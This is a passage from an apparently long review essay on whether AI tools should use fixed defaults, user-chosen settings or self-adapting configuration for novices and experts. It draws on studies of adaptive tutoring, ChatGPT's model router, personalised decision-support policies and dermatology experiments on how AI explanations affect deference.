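This fits the idea that help finding the right control is worth more to people who don't already know where it is. But the comparison is fragile, and Amin and colleagues call it exploratory. The difference between the groups had a p-value of .027, not corrected for multiple comparisons. Amin and colleagues compared the groups on at least 13 measures, and 13 independent tests would produce at least one result below .05 about half the time even if the groups didn't differ. The professionals' ratings also started near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall.

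This comparison is about who should choose the controls at the start. It isn't a clean test of user-set configuration, because people could adjust the controls in both versions. Intermediate users may have found a purely user-set editor more tiring.

### Users who don't know what to choose

A person has to know something about a subject to notice what an explanation has left out, so beginners may be poor judges of whether they need a longer one. Experts can choose badly too. The senior engineer could reasonably select an "expert" preset and then get thin explanations of Rust.

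Better presets can solve part of this problem. Naming a preset after the job, such as "explain every line", instead of calling it "expert" means users don't have to rate their own skill. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend starting everyone with simple presets and showing finer controls only to those who ask for them. This is close to Shneiderman's layers, and it avoids showing newcomers eight sliders. The training-wheels experiments suggest that a well-chosen starting version can help beginners, although participants didn't have to pick it from a list.

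Supporters can also suggest that users make these decisions outside the task. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 47% wanted to adjust system prompts through a settings page, and 38% wanted to do so when they first used the product. Yan's experiment on agent permissions adds evidence from behaviour, since people who wrote rules in advance blocked more overreach than those who approved each action as it came up.

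But people often discover what they need only when they see the output. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues asked for a slide deck about bats and got pictures with hardly any text. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," said the participant, who wanted to tell the agent what they did and didn't know. Few people would think to set that up beforehand. It seems sensible to put settings where a mistake could do serious damage, such as what an agent may delete, into the initial setup, and to keep those where mistakes are minor and reversible, such as the amount of explanation, easy to change during the work.

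People may not use the settings at all. McGrenere and colleagues suggest that users rarely customise software because the tools for doing so are complicated and take time to learn. Most of their participants did customise, using a mechanism they rated 4.3 out of 5 for ease of use. But the participants' personal version of the software started with only six functions, so anyone who wanted to work in it had to add more. Users of a chatbot that already gives passable answers have no such need to change its settings.

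### Preferences and errors

A setting can suit someone and still leave them exposed to mistakes. Ana, who over-relied on the AI in the earlier example, might well prefer short, confident replies, but if she turns off the caveats, she may lose the few cues that would have made her check. The Claude Code users who loosened their permission rules presumably got fewer interruptions, as they wanted, but often had weaker protection as a result.

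The studies of chatbot personality, system prompts, image editing and agents don't show how serious this problem is, because none of them measured how often people followed wrong AI answers. They recorded what people preferred, how they felt and what they did with the controls. That is good evidence of whether people found the settings comfortable and suited to them, but people who feel in control may still miss errors. To test whether choosing settings affects how many errors people catch, researchers would need to let some people choose their settings, assign settings to others, plant mistakes in the AI's answers and count how many each group accepted.

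Supporters can reply that users should be free to change only some settings. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues similarly propose that designers guarantee the personality traits that nearly everyone relies on, such as decency and serviceability, and leave the others adjustable. For agents, the fixed part would be a small set of protections that no preset or instruction could remove. Claude Code's auto mode already does a little of this when it sets aside a user's broadest "allow" rules. This would give the supporters of a single default part of what they want, since the maker would decide the settings that matter most for safety. Users would still control a good deal. For example, someone who wanted only the final result could hide the agent's running log but would still get a message when the agent was stuck or about to delete something.

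## The case for tools that adapt themselves to the user

Supporters of adaptive configuration point out that the people who most need a different setting, such as beginners, are often the least able to choose it themselves. The right amount of help also changes too often for anyone to keep adjusting it by hand. The senior engineer might need no explanation for one line of Rust and a full paragraph for the next. Software that could detect the difference would change the setting for her each time.

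Research on teaching software somewhat supports the worry about beginners. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews work on letting learners control their own instruction. The findings were inconclusive, but control harmed learning more often than it helped. Kalyuga argues that learners can take control once they know enough about the subject, but need help choosing their instruction when they know little.

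### The expertise reversal effect

Guidance that lets a beginner make progress may do little for advanced learners, and can even hold them back. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

In a 2005 experiment that Kalyuga describes, Leahy and Sweller had primary school pupils learn to read a bus timetable. Some pupils studied worked examples, while others imagined carrying out the steps. Studying the examples worked better when the pupils were beginners, but imagining the steps worked better two weeks later, when the same pupils knew the material fairly well. A second experiment, with temperature graphs, found the same pattern with stronger effects.

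Kalyuga attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a little new information at a time. A beginner without guidance has to search for a method by trial and error, which uses up capacity they need for learning. An advanced learner already has a method in long-term memory, so reconciling it with detailed guidance takes effort and adds little.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, people with little prior knowledge learned more from high-support teaching than from low-support teaching, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.505), while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned more from low-support teaching (d = −0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. If an AI tutor had similar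 effects, giving everyone the same level of support would leave one group or the other learning considerably less than it could.

Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean fluency in one specific class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at paper-folding. On this view, a tool should adapt to what the person can do in the task at hand.

The expertise reversal studies measured learning, but people often use AI for other reasons. A lawyer who needs a contract checked by five o'clock isn't trying to get better at reading contracts. A longer explanation helps her only if it helps her catch a mistake, and the studies didn't test that.

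### Stereotypes and inference from behaviour

The simplest adaptive tools sort people into types and apply a set of assumptions, called a user stereotype, to everyone of a given type. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Elaine Rich built a program called Grundy that asked readers to describe themselves in a few words, matched the words to stereotypes and recommended novels accordingly. A coding assistant could similarly use a clue, such as the job title "student", to classify someone as a beginner and switch on long explanations and frequent approval prompts. Stereotypes work before the software has seen the person do anything. But an assistant that relied on job titles would wrongly treat the senior engineer as an expert when she asks about Rust.

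To infer skill from behaviour, the software records some of what a person does during the task, estimates their skill from it, changes the support, and repeats the cycle. Kalyuga describes a quick test of this kind, in which learners see a problem briefly and give only their first step towards solving it. Given 2(3x − 1) = 10, a beginner might multiply out the bracket, someone more practised might write 3x − 1 = 5, and an expert might go straight to x = 2. The more steps a person skips correctly, the more they probably know.

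Kalyuga and Sweller built this test into an algebra tutorial for high school students. An initial test set the amount of guidance, and further tests during the session determined whether the student moved on or repeated a stage. Each new stage replaced more of the worked steps with problems to solve. Students in the comparison group either got the same tasks as a partner in the adaptive group, whether or not those tasks suited them, or worked through the whole set. The adaptive group gained more knowledge, with an effect size of 0.46. In a later study that also used students' ratings of task difficulty, the effect size was 0.55.

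Algebra suits this approach because a single step reveals so much about a student's skill. A chatbot has to work from messier evidence, such as how someone words a question, and may misjudge their skill. It may also track something other than skill. Kalyuga complained in 2007 that most adaptive teaching software tracked browsing patterns, preferences and "learning styles" instead of knowledge, even though matching teaching to traits other than prior knowledge had given much less consistent results.

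Evidence from teaching more generally is mixed. Sibley and Fabian found that students who received technology-enhanced adaptive teaching did better on delayed measures of learning than students taught in the usual way, but not on immediate measures. The effect also depended on the subject and the level of adaptation. A company that judged an adaptive tool by its users' same-day results could miss a real benefit.

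### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

Adaptive software can also choose which AI model answers a question. OpenAI introduced this to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Until then, people who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, generally had to select one. OpenAI added a router, software that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said the router's choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals including when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct.

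Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported a few days later that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The increase suggests that many people hadn't been using the manual control. The models changed on the same day as the selection method, so the router may not explain the whole increase. The figures also don't measure whether people got better answers.

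Many users were still angry. OpenAI had removed the menu of older models, including GPT-4o, whose manner some people had grown attached to. The router broke down for part of launch day, which Altman said had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users also couldn't easily see which model had answered them. Within about a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers and added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". In December 2025 it removed automatic routing for users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, who then got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves.

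The complaints about GPT-4o were mostly about losing a particular model, so they are weak evidence of whether people object to routing itself. The other complaints are more relevant, because when the router failed, people had no visible setting to check and could only conclude that the new model was bad.

OpenAI's description of the router covered the question and the conversation but didn't mention the user's skill. A nurse and a worried parent might type the same question about a child's fever and need different answers. This kind of routing can give both a model that reasons for longer, but it doesn't by itself fit the answer to what each of them knows.

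### Learning which support helps whom

A more ambitious approach is to measure which kind of help improves a particular person's decisions. Researchers call the resulting rule a decision support policy. For a user u and a case x, the software selects a form of support a from those available:

best support(u, x) = the a that maximises [ P(correct | u, x, a) − λ × T(u, x, a) ]

P(correct | u, x, a) is the probability that this user gets this case right with this support, and T is the time they are expected to take. The number λ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up to save a second. Here is an invented example in which λ is 0.1 percentage points per second:

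| Support | Novice: accuracy, time | Novice: score | Expert: accuracy, time | Expert: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 20 s | 58 | 92%, 15 s | 90.5 |
| AI answer | 78%, 25 s | 75.5 | 90%, 20 s | 88 |
| AI answer and explanation | 80%, 60 s | 74 | 91%, 50 s | 86 |

The policy would show the novice the AI's answer and give the expert no assistance. Adding an explanation would raise the novice's accuracy by two points, but at this value of λ, that gain isn't worth another 35 seconds. If λ were zero, the policy would show the novice the explanation too.

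Nobody knows these probabilities when a new user arrives, so the software has to learn them. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, present a tool for this called Modiste. Their rule has no time term. It selects the form of support with the lowest expected error, which amounts to setting λ to zero. Modiste learns by trial, using a method known as a contextual bandit, after the gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best:

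1. It starts by assuming a 50% error rate for every form of support on every kind of case.
2. When a case arrives, it selects a form of support, and the person makes the decision.
3. It records whether the person was right and updates its estimate for that support on similar cases.
4. For the next case, it selects the support with the lowest estimated error, after an adjustment that encourages it to keep exploring.

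One version of Modiste estimates a user's error rate from similar past cases. Suppose the next question is about biology, and the user got four of ten similar questions wrong when working alone but two of ten wrong when she saw a language model's answer. The estimated error rates are 40% and 20%, so Modiste would normally show her the model's answer.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the tool in simulations and with 80 people. In one task, people identified animals in pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of how other people had labelled the picture. The researchers corrupted some images so that the model was more useful for deer and cats, while the human labels were more useful for horses and frogs. In another task, people answered questions on computer science, US foreign policy, biology and elementary mathematics, with or without answers from an early OpenAI language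 model. The researchers compared the personalised policies with giving everyone the same support throughout, and with a shared policy based on a majority vote among ten learned policies.

In the simulations, personalised policies did better for users with certain patterns of strengths and weaknesses. Where personalisation offered no advantage, Modiste performed as well as the best single form of support. The experiments with people also found practical benefits in settings where users gained from having support. These results are encouraging, but the picture task favoured personalisation because the researchers had built in the differences that the software needed to find. If everyone in a workplace benefits from the same support, a tested default would provide it without the trial period.

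During the trial period, the software learns partly by giving people support that turns out to be worse than the alternatives. Three forms of support and five kinds of animal make 15 combinations, so 60 decisions provide an average of only four observations for each. Modiste also needs the right answer soon after every decision, which is easy to provide in an experiment. But a hospital may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, and a chatbot's maker may never find out whether an answer to someone's tax question was.

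Other researchers have avoided experimenting on each new user by learning from records of earlier ones. In 2024, Zana Buçinca and colleagues used such records to train policies that choose when and how to show AI advice. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people whose support came from a policy trained for accuracy made more accurate decisions than people with any other AI support. Policies trained to help people learn the task succeeded only some of the time. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues, also in 2024, gave people logic puzzles under time pressure, the situation in which λ matters most. Time pressure changed which kinds of assistance were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from others. A tool that adapts only to a person's subject knowledge would not account for time pressure or over-reliance.

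### Choosing which mistakes the AI makes

Adaptation can change which mistakes an AI system makes, as well as how it presents its answers. A system that looks for clogged blood vessels typically computes a score for each vessel and flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it miss fewer clogged vessels but raise more false alarms. Two versions with different thresholds can therefore have the same accuracy but make very different errors. The threshold is a setting that somebody has to choose, even if users never see a control for it. Developers often base it on which mistake does more harm. In a cancer test, for example, they may accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a tumour.

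*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the choice should also depend on the user. The 58 participants were volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project in which the public helps Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains. The volunteers judged whether the vessel in each video was flowing or stalled. All had done the task before, but their skill varied widely.

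Each person judged 140 videos in four stages, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 150. They practised on 20 videos with feedback, then judged 40 alone without feedback, which measured their skill. They judged the next 40 with an AI assistant's recommendations and feedback, and the last 40 with the recommendations but no feedback. The researchers simulated the assistant to control its errors exactly, and randomly assigned each volunteer one of three versions, each right on 75% of videos. The table shows each version's errors in a stage of 40 videos and the results for volunteers of middling skill.

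| Assistant | Stalled vessels missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 20 flowing vessels) | Middle performers' accuracy, alone and then with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 66% → 70% |
| Few false alarms | 9 | 1 | 68% → 72% |
| Few missed stalls | 1 | 9 | 70% → 80% |

Only the improvement from 70% to 80% was statistically significant. Six of the eight middle performers who used that assistant ended up more accurate than the AI, compared with five of the 13 who used the version with few false alarms and two of the 12 who used the balanced version.

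This is probably because the volunteers had their own bias. Working alone, they recognised about 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. The assistant that rarely missed a stall made up for this weakness. Its many false alarms concerned flowing vessels, which the volunteers were good at recognising, so they could often reject the bad advice. Overall, they followed about 32% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 52% from the assistant that raised few false alarms.

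The effects also differed by skill. Inkpen and colleagues grouped the volunteers by their accuracy when working alone. The two reliance rates in this table use the plain definitions and are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Group | People | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% | 64% | 23% |
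| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% | 40% | 23% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% | 20% | 9% |

Among the low performers, 15 improved and one stayed the same, but as a group they remained below the AI's 75%, so they would have done better by following every recommendation. The middle performers varied most: 20 improved, two stayed the same and 11 got worse. High performers were the best at telling good advice from bad, but their average didn't change. The type of assistant made no significant difference for low or high performers.

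When researchers sort people by one score and then test them again, the lowest scorers tend to improve a little by chance. That probably explains little of the improvement here, because the low performers had also scored only 53% in the practice stage. A bigger problem is that the most interesting result comes from only eight people. Across all 58 volunteers, the three assistants did not differ significantly in how much they helped. None of the assistants adapted to its user, either. The study shows what a well-matched assistant might achieve, but a working product would still have to identify which assistant suits each user.

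Supporters of adaptation can also point to how few participants knew which kind of error their assistant made more often. When the researchers asked about this after the final stage, 33 people who had used one of the lopsided assistants answered. Only nine identified the right kind, and 21 thought the errors were evenly split. People who can't tell which mistakes their assistant tends to make are unlikely to choose the version that suits them, even with a clearly labelled control.

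Inkpen and colleagues suggest tuning AI systems to individual users, or to groups of similar users while data on each person is scarce. This tuning has limits. Users may stop trusting an assistant that raises too many false alarms about things they know well. The best match for the user may also conflict with the needs of the task. A radiologist who flags too many harmless shadows might be more accurate with an assistant that flags few, but a hospital might refuse to risk the extra missed tumours.

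### Adaptation that users can see and correct

As a compromise, the software could adapt but show the user what it has inferred and let them change it. An assistant might display "Explaining ownership rules because you seem new to Rust", with a button to correct the assumption. The engineer wouldn't have to find a setting in advance, and she could quickly fix a wrong guess.

In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that learners wanted something like a tool that adapts itself to the user. Eighteen graduate students worked on programming or writing tasks with ChatGPT, first on its own and then with ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on students' prompts to encourage them to think for themselves. The students then designed improvements to ChatWise.

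Several users found ChatWise's feedback badly matched to their skill or situation. One programmer called it "very base-level/generic" and didn't want to explain in a prompt what a set is, a basic programming concept. Another had already solved the problem and only wanted help with a small formatting error, but got a red warning about asking for direct assistance. A third followed ChatWise's advice to break the problem into smaller steps, but it still treated the smaller requests as too direct.

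Most of the students wanted the guidance to adapt automatically to their expertise and task, but also wanted to control how it adapted. One group proposed a setting for experience level, with like and dislike buttons that would shape later feedback. Another wanted adjustable detail, tone and format, and a way to reply when the advice didn't fit. One student suggested that ChatWise could remember earlier tasks if the user consented. Fan and colleagues conclude that learners should be able to inspect and revise the assumptions behind personalised support.

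The students had backgrounds related to AI, interface design or learning analytics, so they may have been unusually keen on controls. The study is evidence that some informed users want adaptation they can correct. Because nobody built or tested the students' proposals, it does not show whether such users would correct the adaptation well.

Letting users correct the software could bring back the original problem, because a beginner who finds long explanations tedious can claim to be an expert and lose the help they need. Asking users for facts may be safer than asking them to choose settings, since "Have you written Rust before?" is easier to answer accurately than "How much guidance do you need?" Kalyuga describes a related approach from teaching, in which the software tells learners how much they know and what to practise next, but leaves them some control over the decision.

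### Unpredictability and loss of control

Critics object that people can't learn to use a tool well if it keeps changing. In Findlater and McGrenere's menu comparison, people were slower with a menu that rearranged itself than with a fixed one. Supporters can reply that moving a button disrupts a habit, but lengthening an explanation in its usual place does not. They can also propose that the software make changes only between tasks and announce them.

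This reply is less convincing when the AI's errors change. Most of the Stall Catchers volunteers couldn't describe the mistakes of an assistant that stayed the same, and a shifting pattern would be harder to learn. But middle performers improved with the well-matched assistant even though few people had worked out what mistakes it made. Adaptation may therefore improve someone's decisions without improving their understanding of the tool. That may be acceptable while the match is good, but if it goes wrong, the person has little chance of noticing.

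Loss of control depends partly on whose goals the software serves. Whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for speed, and an employer might choose a higher value than the person responsible for the mistakes would. A company that pays for the computing also has a reason to send more questions to its cheaper model. A visible override helps users, as OpenAI's "Thinking" option did, but only if they realise they need it. Makers could also publish what their software optimises for, so that outsiders can check whether it serves the user.

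Even a goal everyone accepts, such as accuracy, can have unwelcome effects. A policy trained only for accuracy may keep giving a novice the AI's answer because that produces the best result in each case, and the novice may never learn to work without it. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a policy can also be trained to promote learning, though less reliably.

Adaptive tools are also harder to test in advance, because each user may end up with a different version. Makers can reduce this problem by letting the software choose among a few forms of support they have already tested, as Modiste does with its two or three. They would still have to test how the software switches between them, including what happens when it misclassifies a user.

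## Whether novices and experts respond differently to the same AI advice

Adapting a tool to its user's skill is worthwhile only if novices and experts need different things from it. Xu and colleagues examined this in unusual detail in their dermatology experiments, released as a preprint in December 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

### How the dermatology experiments worked

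In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person completed a short tutorial and then judged 12 images. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten of them (83.3%).

In the second study, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians, who had practiced for six years on average, typed their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The conditions included eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was right on about 79% of the images.

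The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four forms of AI output:

- a bare prediction, which gave the AI's diagnosis and its confidence
- a heat map, which marked the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the diagnosis
- similar images, which were three other photographs with the same diagnosis
- a text explanation, which gave reasons for the diagnosis in a few bullet points

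A language model, GPT-4V, wrote the text explanations, but another model made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V each diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons for it, keep to criteria it was certain of, and add nothing else. Every explanation therefore gave only reasons in favor of the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. They ran the experiments in 2024, and a current model that was free to disagree or express doubt might affect people differently.

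Everyone answered twice, and the order of events also varied at random. In the human-first condition, people answered alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise. In the AI-first condition, they saw the output with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered after the output disappeared.

### What explanations did to lay people's answers

AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. These figures must come from the human-first condition, because only participants in that condition first answered without help. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form of output.

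| AI output | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures come from the preprint. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026), which describes the journal version, gives the same figures (13.4, 21.1 and 14.6).

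Each form of advice that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if people were deferring to it. The difference between the two situations was 34.5 points with text explanations and 23.2 with bare predictions. That 11.3-point gap is statistically significant (p = .032), but neither the extra gain from explanations when the AI was right (p = .183) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (p = .108) is significant on its own. The overall advantage of explanations over bare predictions was not significant either (p = .102). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations made lay people more deferential than that explanations helped or hurt them overall.

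In one of the misleading cases, for example, the AI called an abnormal but non-cancerous mole a melanoma. The explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other, which is a standard warning sign. GPT-4V rarely invented such features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person who reads about asymmetry and then looks at the photograph again may well find some.

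Lay people also struggled to tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, participants benefited more from poor text explanations than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. When the AI was wrong, text explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

Nearly all of the overall improvement was on ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas barely changed, so the AI was useful mostly for helping people avoid false alarms.

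### Were the physicians resilient?

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever form it took. With correct advice, the first diagnosis they listed was right about 33% of the time, up from 11.5% without AI. They gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 percentage points) and least from the text explanation (17.7 percentage points).

Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. Their average was 8.1 points higher than with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, as Digital Health Insights also notes. The 95% confidence interval runs from explanations being 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

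The physicians may have appeared to resist wrong advice because they were rarely right on their own and so had few correct answers to lose. If the images the AI got wrong were about as hard as the rest, and the physicians had followed the AI every time, their accuracy on those images would have fallen by only about 11.5 points. Lay people's accuracy started near 70%, so it could have fallen much more.

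Accuracy scores also miss some over-reliance in open-ended tasks. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, and the physician first writes "ringworm" but switches to eczema after the AI wrongly suggests it. She has followed bad advice, but her score doesn't change because both answers are wrong. The lay task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer gave up a correct one. The physicians may therefore have followed more wrong advice than their scores show.

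The physicians ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right on roughly four in five images, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right on only one in three. Even if the AI was also right on all of those images, the physicians failed to put its correct diagnosis first about three times in five. Some of them listed it second or third, since the share of cases with the right answer anywhere in their top three rose from 16.1% to about 60%. But they still left out at least a quarter of the AI's correct diagnoses. They resemble Ben in the earlier example, who catches wrong answers but also rejects right ones.

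With text explanations, the correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This advantage could matter in practice even if explanations don't improve accuracy, because a physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist.

### What the medical students add

The lay people and the physicians saw different advice. The two experiments used different tasks, diseases and diagnostic AI models, and GPT-4V wrote for a different reader in each. Xu and colleagues say that the experiments aren't directly comparable. The medical students are a better comparison for the physicians because they saw the same kind of advice on the same task.

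The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. People counted as deferential if they gave correct answers only on images the AI got right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease.

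This measure does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any image correctly. Given two images on which the AI is wrong, she will misdiagnose both 78% of the time, and the researchers would class her as deferential. Students may therefore look more deferential than physicians partly because they know less.

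The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that deferential lay people were less accurate than others before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%). People who already knew an answer that the AI got wrong were more likely to end up in the non-deferential group. Getting one more image right out of 12 raises a person's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, more than the 6.7-point gap between the groups. The finding may still be true, but the figures are weak evidence for the popular conclusion that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

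Deference did not fall steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI describes resilience as scaling directly with clinical experience. In the preprint's combined analysis of students and physicians, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than people with one to three years, but those with five to ten years, or more than 20, did not clearly differ from the one-to-three-year group. Among physicians alone, years in practice had no clear effect, while those who did better on three short reasoning puzzles were less often deferential. A habit of checking one's first thought may protect people as much as medical knowledge does.

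Which setting would help novices depends on why they follow bad advice. A warning to double-check could help those who partly know the answer but defer to the AI, but it would do little for those who don't know better and have no way to check.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

A tool's maker can choose when the AI gives its answer as well as how much it explains. Columbia DBMI reports that the timing mattered almost as much as expertise. The preprint calls the results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but the statistics are less decisive.

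Among lay people, the share classed as deferential was seven to ten percentage points higher when the AI's output came first, depending on its form. None of the four differences was significant on its own (p = .067 to .170). But they came from four separate groups and were similar in size and direction, so together they are stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

The pattern was less consistent among physicians. With text explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI advice came first, or about 12 points after adjustment, which was not significant (p = .150). With heat maps and similar images, the adjusted difference was nine or ten points, also not significant. With the prediction alone, there was no difference. Explanations may anchor physicians most when they have not yet formed a view, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

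The flaw in the deference measure is less serious here, because random assignment should have spread skill evenly between the two groups. However, the groups differed in more than order, because only the human-first group could still see the AI's output when giving their final answers.

Order made no measurable difference to final accuracy in either group. When an AI is right about 80% of the time, the number of correct answers people gain by deferring to it can roughly equal the number they lose.

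### The cost of one default

Suppose a company has to choose between explanations and bare predictions for everyone. For lay users, the net benefit of either can be written as:

net gain = a × G − (1 − a) × w × L

Here, a is the AI's accuracy, G is the number of points people gain when the AI is right, and L is the number they lose when it is wrong. The weight w is how much losing a correct answer to bad advice counts relative to gaining one from good advice. If w is 1 and the AI is 83.3% accurate, the net gain is about 7.7 points for explanations and 4.7 for bare predictions, so the company should choose explanations.

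One good reason to set w above 1 is that a person misled by a fluent explanation may be more confident in the wrong answer, and so less likely to see a doctor. The table shows how the net gain per 1,000 lay judgements changes as w rises.

| Weight on answers lost to bad advice | Text explanation | Bare prediction | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +77 | +47 | 0 |
| 3 | +6 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −29 | −26 | 0 |

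Bare predictions become worse than no AI when w, the weight given to bad advice, reaches about 2.9, and predictions with explanations do so at about 3.2. Bare predictions are the better of the two only when w is above about 3.7, where both are already worse than no AI. On these figures, a company worried enough about bad advice to drop the explanations should drop the predictions too.

This holds for any level of AI accuracy, because explanations have a better ratio of gains to losses (13.4 to 21.1) than bare predictions do (8.6 to 14.6). Whenever a bare prediction is better than nothing, adding an explanation is better still. But the two ratios are so close that slightly different results could reverse the conclusion.

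The AI's accuracy matters as well as the weight. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the study, points out in Zewe that wrong advice hurt lay people more than right advice helped them, and that they came out ahead only because the AI was so good. With w at 1, explanations would do more harm than good if the AI's accuracy fell below about 61%, and predictions without explanations would do so below about 63%.

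These calculations treat the average effects as exact, although the differences between the two forms are uncertain. They also assume that people would respond to a less accurate AI as they did to this one, when they might notice its mistakes and trust it less. They count a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although patients would not, and they leave out the time it takes to read an explanation.

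Which default would suit lay people and physicians together? These are the overall gains for each group, in percentage points:

| Default for everyone | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 4.8 | 25.8 |
| Heat map | 5.5 | 21.6 |
| Similar images | 6.3 | 21.0 |
| Text explanation | 7.7 | 17.7 |

The options rank in exactly opposite orders in the two columns. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is suggestive but little more, because none of the individual gaps is firm. If the figures are taken at face value, giving everyone a bare prediction would leave lay people 2.9 points below their best option, while giving everyone an explanation would leave physicians 8.1 points below theirs. The bare prediction is therefore the better compromise if the two groups use the tool equally often, but explanations produce more correct answers in total if lay people use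 it more than about 2.8 times as often as physicians. This comparison gives a point the same weight in both groups, although the physicians' task was much harder and their answers would affect other people.

Xu and colleagues recommend designing for each group rather than using a single default. They suggest that lay people might do better with similar images, which encourage comparison, than with persuasive text. Similar images misled lay people less than text did (17.0 points against 21.1), but more than the prediction alone (14.6). For clinicians, the researchers suggest a brief rationale in routine cases and fuller evidence when the AI disagrees with the clinician's first diagnosis.

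Developers could do much of this tailoring without software that recognises skill, because a hospital system and a consumer skin-checking app are separate products whose makers know roughly who uses them. Tailoring is hardest for a general-purpose chatbot, which physicians and patients both use through the same text box.

A setting that asks users for their own answer before showing the AI's might suit both groups. Asking first did not reduce final accuracy, and it probably reduced deference among lay people and possibly among physicians. But it takes more effort. A physician may accept the extra step when a diagnosis is uncertain, while a worried person who has just photographed a mole may not want to guess before seeing the app's answer.

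### Experts in other settings

Experts can be easier to mislead than the physicians seemed to be. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions also misled experienced radiologists reading mammograms. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier dermatology experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin. Xu and colleagues infer that physicians may adopt more of an AI's mistakes when it is less accurate, especially in difficult cases. In at least one radiology study, experience did not predict who benefited from AI help.

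Experts sometimes do better when AI advice comes with explanations. The physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study were generalists, but *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists. Their accuracy averaged 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations added, a statistically significant difference (p = .013). With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If a tool had hidden explanations from experts by default because of the primary care results, these dermatologists would have been less accurate on average. Showing explanations by default because of the dermatologists' average would still have been the wrong choice for 20 of them.

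Experts' more consistent weakness may be ignoring good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues review earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to dismiss correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In another study they cite, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's suggestions because they found them too demanding to evaluate.

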